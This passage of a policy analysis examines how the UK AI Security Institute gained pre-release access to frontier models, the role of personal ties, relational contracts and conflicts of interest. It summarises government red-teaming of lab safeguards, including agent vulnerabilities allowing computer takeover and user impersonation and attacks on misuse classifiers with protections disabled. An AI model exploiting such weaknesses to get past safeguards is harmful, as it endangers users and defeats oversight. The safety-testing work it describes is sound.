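Much less is known about the other large developers. Nolan wrote that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but had published no safety report for it by late August. CEPA listed Microsoft among the companies that had recently agreed to share frontier models before deployment, but named no Microsoft model. Ministers could supply much of this missing information, but Narayan has declined to.

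| Model and release date | Known former staff at the institute | UK access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | Irving (hired, not yet started) | Yes | TIME |
| Claude 3, March 2024 | None | No | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | None | Yes | Hersey |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | None | Yes, jointly with the US institute | NIST |
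| o1, late 2024 | Leung, Irving | Yes | TIME |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Irving, Summerfield | No, only afterwards | TIME |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | None | Not established | – |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | None | Not established | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Leung, Irving | Yes | CEPA |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | None | Yes, for under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Irving, Summerfield | Yes | Pichai |
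| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | Yes, while closed to the public | TNW |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Leung, Irving | Not established | Digital Watch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None | No, according to the Financial Times | TNW |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Leung, Irving (departure announced) | Yes | TNW |
| Microsoft models, 2026 | None | Agreement reached, no model named | CEPA |

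"Not established" does not mean that a lab refused, since the test may have been secret or recorded in company release documents other than the sources listed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on their 2023 pledges to the American government. A zero meant only that they had found no adequate public evidence from the company, which could have kept its promise without publishing anything.

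For twelve of the releases, it is clear whether the institute got early access. Labs with known alumni at the institute gave it in five cases out of six, and Anthropic, which had none, gave it in four out of six, a difference of one model. If Gemini Ultra counts as a case without a tie, because Irving had not started work, the figures are even closer, at four out of five and five out of seven. Labs and governments are also more likely to announce a test than its absence, so the true rates are probably lower for all the labs. The Financial Times, for example, called Mythos 5.1 the first major model kept from the institute before launch, but seems to have overlooked Gemini 2.5 Pro.

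Including Meta and xAI strengthens the case that personal ties helped secure access, since neither company has any known alumni among the institute's leaders or any confirmed early tests. But people who join a government safety institute tend to come from labs that employed many safety researchers, and those labs are more likely to want outside testing. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could have supplied both staff and models for that reason, without one causing the other.

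### Other reasons to let the testers in

A lab's home country has not reliably predicted whether it shares unreleased models. In early 2024, only the London-based lab seemed to have shared one. But Anthropic opened Claude 3.5 Sonnet within months, and Google DeepMind later withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro while still based in London. Location seemed relevant again in September 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, when British officials feared that only Washington would review frontier models, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported. But OpenAI is American too, and the institute tested its GPT-6 Astra at almost the same time. Location probably matters because of what a lab's own government asks of it, which can change quickly.

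Labs might also give access to forestall regulation. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described the big picture as "attempts to keep strict US and UK rules at bay". The timing fits this explanation at first. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, and access widened that year. In February 2025 the press reported that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate, and a month later Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro untested by the institute. However, OpenAI and Anthropic kept sharing models that summer and autumn, and Google resumed in November, though no British law was imminent. Labs could still be sharing models so that a law never looks necessary, but that version of the theory would fit any outcome. European rules may also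 have mattered, since the EU's 2025 code of practice calls for outside evaluation regardless of what Britain does.

Reputation explains Google's behaviour better. The company withheld a model, got months of bad publicity for it, and then named the UK institute in the launch post for the next generation. This is only one case, and by then Google had other reasons to please the British government, since the December memorandum also covered economic opportunities from AI, including fusion energy. A general concern for looking responsible doesn't predict access very well either. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study, at 83%, on evidence up to December 2024, yet it was the last of the three labs to open a model to the institute. Meta scored at least 60%, and no early British test of a Meta model has been confirmed. Reputation probably influences labs when journalists or MPs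 can embarrass them over a particular model that nobody outside the company checked.

The companies prefer to explain early access as a way to get free expert testing, and GPT-5 is the best case for that explanation. OpenAI got a list of serious flaws at no charge while it could still fix them. Charnock and colleagues add that outside results help a company show governments and the public that a model is safe enough to release. If free testing were the main motive, labs should be keenest to share the models that worry them most. Mythos Preview fits this pattern, as does GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not fit, since Google's own tests had raised a cyber warning. Labs seem to weigh the value of a test against the delay it causes, and Google was in a hurry in March 2025.

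Government testers can also know things that labs don't, such as what a real weapons programme would need. CEPA cited access to national security information as one reason government institutes are useful. The UK institute has strengthened its national security expertise by making Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, its interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Testers can use what they know to choose the questions and judge the answers. This could explain why a lab would want a government tester for weapons and hacking in particular, but not why labs give early access in general, because private testers get it too. Apollo Research, for example, had the same few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the institute did.

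METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had deeper access to a lab than the UK institute is publicly known to have had. In March 2026 it carried out the first "embedded assessment" of a frontier lab's internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). In such an assessment, evaluators get access much like an employee's to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR has no regulatory power and is not part of any government, so state secrets and fear of the tester's own government cannot easily explain this access. But its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, so the case does not show whether METR owed its access to skill, acquaintance or both.

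## What each side gains, and why cooperation lasts without a contract

Comparing releases does not separate the effects of testers' skill from those of their personal ties very well. Following a single round of testing helps, because at each step we can ask whether a capable tester who knew no one at the lab would have done just as well. Labs and institutes don't mention who already knew whom when they describe their tests, so we have to infer the answers from the kind of work each step involves.

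### One round of testing

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff design and review their tests, and even draft the outline of the report, before they receive the model, so that they can begin as soon as it arrives. They want to test models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, but only the lab knows when such a model will be ready, and no law makes it tell anyone. A friend at the lab could make sure the institute hears early enough to free up staff, which is probably a real advantage for a new tester. Once the two organisations have worked together a few times, any named contact can send the same notice.

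The two sides also need confidentiality terms. The institute gives each company and each pre-release test its own code name, and restricts information to named people who need it. In return, it wants the guarantee against logging that the labs first gave in 2023. Britain's first detailed agreements took months to negotiate, and personal trust may have sped up the talks. But lawyers and security staff usually have to approve such terms, and a shared past in research is unlikely to sway them. They want to know whether the tester's computers are secure, which the institute can show by hiring specialists to try to break in.

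Next, the lab sets up access to the model. The institute asks for the version customers will get and a helpful-only version. It also asks to be able to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Each of these takes engineering time and carries some risk, so a lab can easily grant access to the customer version and refuse the rest. Trust between individuals is most likely to win extra access at this stage.

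The lab also decides how long the test lasts. The institute described three tiers of testing, starting with automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these turn up something worrying, staff probe the model by hand for a week or two, and experts may then work on it for several weeks. By these timings, the few days the institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were enough for little more than automated tests. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model to gain time, but a lab would then have to give the institute access to unfinished work.

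During the test, the institute wants regular technical discussions with the lab staff who know the model best. These staff can explain how to get the best performance out of it, which safeguards they plan to add and what their own tests found. If the institute's scores are far below the lab's, for example, the testers may have set something up wrong. Former colleagues have an advantage because they know who built what and can ask a basic question without worrying about how it looks. This probably saves days in a first test, which is a lot when the whole test lasts a week. The advantage should shrink with each round as other testers get to know the lab's staff.

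Finding weaknesses depends almost entirely on skill. The institute tries to report weaknesses to the lab before release, and the lab can check each one by reproducing it, no matter who reported it. The testers must decide how much they can explain without revealing their methods. The institute was still working out how to tell a company about findings that affect national security. When the American agreements were signed in 2024, NIST said the US institute planned to collaborate closely with the British one in giving Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements, so a lab may hear from both governments at once.

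Fixing the problems is up to the company. A friendly engineer might move a report up the queue, but the seriousness of the flaw and the launch date probably matter more.

Testers publish their results last, if at all. After testing OpenAI's o1 together, the two institutes published an overview and a longer technical report, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The UK institute does not treat such results as a certificate of safety because it considers the science too immature. Personal ties don't help at this stage and may do harm, since the public has more reason to believe a favorable result from testers who have no friends at the lab.

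### The collaborations of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what government testers had done with their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects, one with each government.

In the American project, the US centre examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. Early access helped the centre's staff understand how the system was built, and they later tested the released version. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used these to control the computers the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The centre first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way past them that worked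 about half the time. It reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Judging by the order of events, the centre seems to have found the flaws after the launch, so early access probably helped the testers understand the system but did not keep the flaws out of the product.

The British project ran from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It concerned the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI gave the UK institute a good deal that no customer gets:

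- prototypes of the safeguards
- helpful-only versions of the models
- the company's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitoring models that look for misuse
- the ability to have some protections switched off, so that testers could examine the others separately

OpenAI also made sure that its system for banning suspicious accounts did not lock out the testers. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the institute's findings.

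The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content. OpenAI gave no repair times for these, and the one-day figure applies only to the two American findings. OpenAI also did not say that it had fixed everything before GPT-5 came out, although the CEPA article later reported that it had. It did say that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

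Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work. Testers from both governments examined several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to get round its models' safeguards, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. The testers could use models with every level of protection, including none. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, its detailed content rules and its classifiers' scores. The teams were in contact daily during critical phases. Anthropic described several types of weakness but didn't say how many were found or how long they took to fix. One finding was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw.

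In 2025 the UK institute's leaders included Leung and Irving, both from OpenAI, but no known Anthropic alumni. Yet judging by the two accounts, Anthropic seems to have given access about as deep as OpenAI's and to have been in closer contact with the testers at busy times. Anthropic wrote that the work began as "initial consultations" and grew into an ongoing partnership. This suggests that testers can earn a lab's trust through testing, without having worked there. Two companies are a small sample, though, and an old friendship could still have made OpenAI's first meetings easier.

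Neither company's list of what it shared included model weights, training data or an explanation of how it trains its models. Neither mentioned fine-tuning, which the institute had said it needed. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the testers had access to training data, but this is probably a mistake. The same article reported that OpenAI's engineers at first dismissed the two vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI wrote that the US centre had done so. The companies' lists also match The New York Times' account of what the institute gets to see. Without information on training, testers can't easily tell, for example, whether a model does well on a test because it saw similar questions in training.

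Both sides gained from the work. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes: to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. OpenAI valued the governments' knowledge of national security and expected safer products to increase the adoption of AI. But the labs also had other help. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three campaigns, and Anthropic runs public programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. If a lab skips a government test, the government may therefore lose more than the lab does. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* made this point about a model that Anthropic withheld in 2026. The institute could still find problems after the launch, but too late for the company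 to change the safeguards before anyone used them.

Most of what the public knows about the 2025 findings comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. The UK institute and NIST confirmed the work took place and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers found anything that the companies decided not to fix.

### Why businesses keep promises that no court enforces

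OpenAI and Anthropic could legally have stopped these projects at any time, but they kept them going for months and took on considerable extra work. Businesses often cooperate when they aren't legally obliged to, and lawyers and economists have studied why.

Stewart Macaulay, a law professor in Wisconsin, studied how much manufacturers used contract law, mainly by interviewing 68 businessmen and lawyers at 43 companies and six law firms (*Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, 1963). Many companies planned large deals carefully but left much of their ordinary business to a handshake or a brief letter. A packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its orders from four years and found that in 60% to 75% of them, it had failed to agree terms with the customer or to form a legally binding contract. Even companies with a detailed contract often ignored it when something went wrong. One purchasing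 agent explained that you don't quote clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again".

Macaulay thought that other pressures usually made companies keep their commitments without a contract. Most people in business believed that one should keep a commitment. Suppliers wanted repeat orders and worried about their reputation with other customers. Personal relationships also mattered. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for as long as 25 years, exchanging favours and gossip about shortages and prices. Such friendships could also bias purchasing, as when a buyer's engineers, grateful for a supplier's help, wrote specifications that only that supplier could meet.

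Contracts could also do harm. Arguing over unlikely events delayed a deal and showed a lack of trust, and a partner held to a detailed contract might do only what it required. A lawsuit usually ended the relationship. Macaulay found that car dealers sued manufacturers mostly after losing their franchises, when they had no future business to protect.

Much of this fits the relationship between a lab and a government tester. The UK institute decided early on that it needed to stay on good terms with the labs, and neither side could have listed in advance every question an engineer might need to answer. But Macaulay's manufacturers mostly traded goods with an agreed specification, and the buyer could test whether a part met it. "Early or priority access" had no such specification in 2023, so two honest people could much more easily disagree about whether a lab had kept its word.

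Businesses in Macaulay's study were also more likely to want a careful contract when the work was complex and lasted a long time, or when a broken promise would do serious damage. Pre-release testing meets both conditions, but governments didn't get binding terms, probably because the labs had more bargaining power. Macaulay noted that a small supplier had no contract if its large customer preferred not to be bound. William Evan, a sociologist who commented on the study, thought Macaulay still gave too little weight to power. A government that wants to test the best models has only a few labs to ask.

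Macaulay called his study preliminary and warned that his choice of companies could have introduced considerable bias. Still, the study gives a plausible account of how cooperation can last without a contract, in which friendship helps but is rarely enough on its own.

### When it pays to skip a test

Economists later expressed the same idea mathematically. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) defines relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. A court can enforce a promise only if it can check whether someone kept it. A relational contract can cover things that only the two parties can observe, such as whether an engineer gave a helpful answer, but it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that neither side would gain more by breaking it than it would lose later.

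Their main example is a buyer who promises a supplier a bonus for especially good work. Once the work is done, the buyer is tempted to keep the money. If that happens, the supplier never trusts the buyer again, and both fall back on a less profitable way of trading. Baker and colleagues show that the arrangement can last only if the two sides' total temptation to break it is no greater than the extra value it creates in each period divided by the interest rate. This division gives today's value of a gain that continues forever.

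A simplified version for a lab deciding whether to share its next model is:

c ≤ δb/(1 − δ)

Here c is what the lab gains by skipping one test, such as an earlier launch. The value to the lab of each later round of cooperation, compared with having no relationship, is b. The Greek letter δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 for how much weight the lab gives to the next round compared with the present one. If the lab skips the test and the relationship ends, it gains c now but loses δb in the next round, δ²b in the one after that, and so on. These losses add up to δb/(1 − δ), so the lab should keep sharing as long as c is no larger. (This is the economists' condition in another form, because δ = 1/(1 + r) makes δ/(1 − δ) equal to 1/r.)

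Suppose b is 1. If δ is 0.9, the limit on c is 9, so the lab will share its model unless skipping the test is worth more than nine rounds of cooperation. If δ is 0.6, the limit is 1.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured b, c or δ for a real lab.

δ falls if the relationship might end for some other reason, such as the lab's trusted contact in government leaving. If the whole relationship depends on that person, and there is a one-in-three chance that they leave before each new round, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, and the limit drops from 9 to 1.5. But if half the value of each round comes from things that stay when the contact leaves, such as the institute's expertise and a signed memorandum, the limit is 5.25, halfway between the two. A departure should therefore do serious damage only where cooperation was mostly personal, so actual departures are a good test of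 how much the ties mattered.

The formula also helps explain why a lab might share one model and withhold the next. Google was in a hurry when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, so c may have been unusually high, even if the company valued its relationship with the institute as much as ever.

Later events fit the model less well. Baker and colleagues assume that a party who breaks an agreement never gets another one, but Google shared Gemini 3 with the institute eight months after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there is no sign that the institute penalized it for the lapse. If a lab loses only the next round by skipping a test, the limit on c is δb, or 0.9 in the first example. If the testers take it back at once, it loses nothing. The institute can hardly threaten to stop testing, since testing is its job. On this reasoning, labs should skip tests more often than they seem to, so something outside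 the relationship, such as bad publicity or the possibility of a law, probably keeps them cooperating.

The model has only two parties, so it also leaves out the lab's rivals, who may launch sooner if they skip their own tests, and the lab's own government. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK institute would not get the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked for the hold, and by 12 October a British minister was saying that early access would continue, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). A request like that can lead a lab to withhold a model even when its relationship with the testers is still good. The formula also treats sharing as all or nothing, but a lab can technically keep its promise while giving the testers less time or a more restricted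 version of the model. And it treats the lab as one person, although a researcher who values the institute's help may disagree with an executive who wants to launch quickly.

### How labs grant, monitor and end access

Although informal trust is this fragile, labs and testers mostly haven't agreed on standard procedures, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The study, which Google supported, drew on three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. It covered private evaluators and independent researchers, not government bodies, so its findings apply to the UK institute and the US centre only by analogy.

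The study found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. Access decisions were "ad hoc", and what counted as adequate depended on the developer's habits, the evaluator's methods and whatever the two had agreed. This leaves plenty of room for personal ties to influence access, though the study does not report how often they determine it.

Labs have good reasons to be careful. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA language model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for each stage of access, which a contract or memorandum would set out. Before granting access, a lab should vet the evaluators, check their security and limit their access to what the test requires. During testing, it should review their session records and look for patterns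 of questions that suggest someone is trying to copy the model. When testing ends, the evaluators' accounts should expire automatically, and both sides should go through a checklist to make sure nothing remains open.

The last stage, when access should end, is easy to neglect. The study lists access that outlasts its authorised period as a separate risk, and rates that risk high where outsiders can change a model's internals or reach the computers it runs on. Government testers could pose this risk, because someone who leaves an institute may go to work for a rival lab.

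Like the precautions that Charnock and colleagues proposed, these controls work between strangers, so good procedures could in principle replace much of the trust that now comes from acquaintance. But reviewing evaluators' sessions requires keeping records of them, and in 2023 the British government negotiated an agreement that the labs would not do this for the UK institute's tests. A lab that keeps this promise gives up one of its main ways of noticing misuse and has to rely more on what it knows about the testers.

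## What closeness costs: conflicts of interest and evidence from other regulators

Personal ties may lead a lab to show testers more of a model, but they may also lead the testers to go easier on the lab. In the extreme case, which researchers call capture, a public body comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account of capture, George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

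The UK institute and the US centre only partly fit that theory, because neither regulates anyone. The MPs' report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company and the public testers disagree about safety. A captured tester therefore could not waive a fine or grant a licence, but it could drop an awkward test, stop attacking a safeguard a day early, or describe a serious flaw in mild words. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since they rarely know what the testers tried. A lenient test could do more harm than no test if people trust a model more because a government has examined it.

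### Where bias could come from

The most obvious temptation for testers is a later job at a lab. The New York Times reported that staff below the senior leadership of the UK institute earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". A lab is a natural next employer when they leave, which gives them a motive to go easy on it, but there is no public evidence that any tester has softened a finding for this reason. The motive may also be weaker for someone who has already turned down a lab, since they can probably get another offer without doing the lab any favours.

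Shared assumptions are harder to detect because nobody has to do anything wrong. James Kwak, a legal scholar, coined the term "cultural capture" for regulators who adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire them or see them often. The AI Security Institute's leaders include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, who might look for the dangers that labs already worry about and accept a lab's idea of a reasonable safeguard.

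This is only a suspicion. The institute concentrates on biological, chemical and cyber risks, which also worry the labs, but ministers chose that focus, and intelligence agencies would probably have chosen it too. Former lab employees also include some of the labs' harshest critics. On 13 October 2026 MPs heard former OpenAI and Anthropic staff explain the safety concerns that led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's programme for that hearing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), listed Geoffrey Irving on the same panel.

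There is much stronger evidence that testers fear losing access. Irving said openly that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with labs, and British officials had taken the same view in 2023. The risk is real, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026. Semafor reported that, on the day its story ran, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to another outside body, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing the institute for a harsh finding. But testers know that a lab that can choose its testers could drop a demanding one.

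Ministers, too, treat good relations with developers as an achievement. When an MP asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model, the minister volunteered that the institute "maintains strong relationships" with developers, "including Anthropic" (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). This gives the institute a reason not to damage those relationships.

It is unknown whether this fear has ever changed a result, but the institute does not seem badly frightened. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, and it published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

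The New York Times reported that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. It often has a good reason, because a method for defeating a model's safeguards is dangerous in itself. But outsiders can't tell whether a finding was withheld because it is dangerous or because it would embarrass a lab.

A dispute over METR, a private evaluator, shows how deep access can limit what the public gets to check. Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents so it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The published report had redactions, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked for the full text. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing material was commercially sensitive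 and could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a confidential copy, and gave the company a week. METR is not a government body, but a government tester with equally deep access would probably face the same demand for secrecy.

### Ian Hogarth's Anthropic shares

Ian Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic when he became chair of the taskforce that grew into the UK institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out what he agreed with the department's top civil servant. Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope. He sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from his investment in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty,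 another AI company, although the department did not consider it in scope.

The department fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth took the job, rather than on the day he sold. This prevented him from profiting from any rise in Anthropic's value while he was in charge of testing its models, including a rise that his own team's work had helped to cause. It was also expensive for him. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and reported that it could soon reach $900 billion. At that value, a stake kept for the whole period would have grown about 225-fold, before allowing for the shares that Anthropic issued to later investors. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage, "so it wasn't a trivial decision at all".

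Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within the institute's scope, to take no part in government purchases from companies he had a stake in, and to keep what he learned as chair from his outside interests. The sale is easy to verify, but these promises depend more on his good faith, because a colleague can't easily tell whether something he learned at the institute influenced a conversation at Plural.

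Selling the shares removed his financial interest in Anthropic, but not any good opinion of the company that had led him to invest. There is little sign that this opinion got the institute special treatment. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 without a test by the institute, nine months after he took charge there. There is also no sign that the institute went easier on Anthropic than on other labs. Based on the public record, the conflict was serious, but the government handled it fairly well.

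### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

The government handled the case of Matt Clifford, who had led Britain's negotiations with the labs in 2023, less well. When Anthropic announced on 2 September 2026 that he was joining the company, he still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it involving AI. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, he became managing director of international affairs, responsible for Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America, and planned to remain ARIA's chair. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence for the company's technology.

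Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked four things:

- how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence
- what assessment officials had made before they let Clifford hold both jobs
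- what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic
- whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step out of certain decisions

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, before anyone had answered. He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, but The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out.

In his reply to Onwurah on 18 September, the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and agreed safeguards with him in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company. So the department had considered the problem for weeks and concluded that he could do both jobs, but that conclusion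 lasted less than five days once the matter drew public attention.

McDonald agreed that Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November under tighter rules. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic in that time, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald answered Onwurah's first three questions reasonably well, although he described the August assessment without publishing it. He did not directly answer the fourth and arguably most important question, whether some conflicts are too big for recusal to resolve. He did ask officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process.

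Byrne had also written to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, on 7 September, asking six questions (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). McDonald's letter to Onwurah covers some of them, such as when officials knew, but Byrne also asked the government to publish its assessments and to say whether it would review the rules on movement between senior public roles and technology companies.

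ARIA does not test models, so the affair has limited bearing on access. Clifford's link to the UK institute is more relevant, but the three letters barely address it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists him as a member of the institute's advisory board from November 2023 and calls him its vice-chair. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still gave him that title in January 2026. The register may have been out of date, because it also still called him the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities months after Jade Leung had become the prime minister's AI adviser. It is therefore unclear whether he still sat on the institute's board when he agreed to join Anthropic.

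The conditions he accepted as an adviser in 2025 mostly covered investments. He could not buy new AI holdings, had to try to sell his shares in Faculty at a frozen price, and had to keep government information confidential. He needed permission to take another job during the appointment, but the published terms set no waiting period before he could join an AI company afterwards.

Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, but he now works for one of the labs and knows what Britain asked them for in 2023, what it gave up and how badly it wanted to keep them friendly. Confidentiality rules can stop someone from passing on documents, but not from remembering how the government negotiates. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told The Guardian that such knowledge can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

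His move also did not visibly improve British access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 around the time he joined. He had barely started, so this is weak evidence of how much the connection might help later.

### Who else has moved, and under what rules

Clifford was following people he had worked with in Downing Street. Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff, joined Anthropic's external affairs team in 2025. According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025), he attended Sunak's meeting with the lab chiefs in May 2023 as an observer and did not speak. Until the summer of 2026, two years after he left government, he could not lobby the government, deal with it on Anthropic's behalf or advise the company on policies he had worked on. By October he was Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and the programme for the business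 committee's hearing listed him as the company's witness.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments put similar two-year limits on Sunak himself when he became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics, but could not initiate contact with the government for the company. He said he would give his pay to charity. The committee found little or no risk that either job could reasonably be seen as a reward for favours in office. Both men had few dealings with Anthropic while in government.

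These rules are stricter in one way than the safeguards McDonald described for Clifford. McDonald listed no ban on lobbying the British government for Anthropic, although the company hired Clifford to deal with governments.

None of the three was a tester. The clearest case of someone moving from the top of a testing body to a lab is Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US centre when it signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. She left government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. American law allows such moves, but it permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific contract or similar matter that they handled personally. Very senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. While still in office, officials must step aside from matters that affect a company with which they are discussing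 a job. There is no evidence that Kelly's later job affected the agreement with Anthropic, and OpenAI's was similar.

Most of the people known to have left the UK institute did not join frontier labs. Irving co-founded Resolution, a research nonprofit. Peter Wallich, a senior AI risk manager, went to the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Leung stayed in government, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion in September. These are only a few prominent people, and the ordinary engineers who run the tests change jobs without a press release.

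MPs have had some trouble examining these relationships. On 7 September 2026 Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director and formerly Sunak's AI adviser. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Nobody confirmed the request for almost two months, and the institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. It gave evidence at the October hearing, five weeks after the complaint. By comparison, the institute's staff met OpenAI roughly once a week while testing the company's safeguards in 2025. The comparison is a bit unfair, since working with labs is the institute's job and bad administration is the most likely cause of the delay. But Parliament is one of the few bodies in a position to check on any risk from the institute's closeness to the labs.

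### What research on other regulators found

Researchers have studied the "revolving door" between government and industry for decades, mostly by checking whether officials who later took industry jobs had been more lenient while in government. The results conflict, partly because officials can also impress future employers in other ways.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Many of the agency's trial lawyers leave for private law firms. If they went easy on defendants to get those jobs, their cases should have ended more leniently. The researchers measured this by how much of investors' losses the agency recovered,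 whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the agency named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, the lawyers who later left had been tougher, although there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Winning cases seems to have been a good way to advertise their skill.

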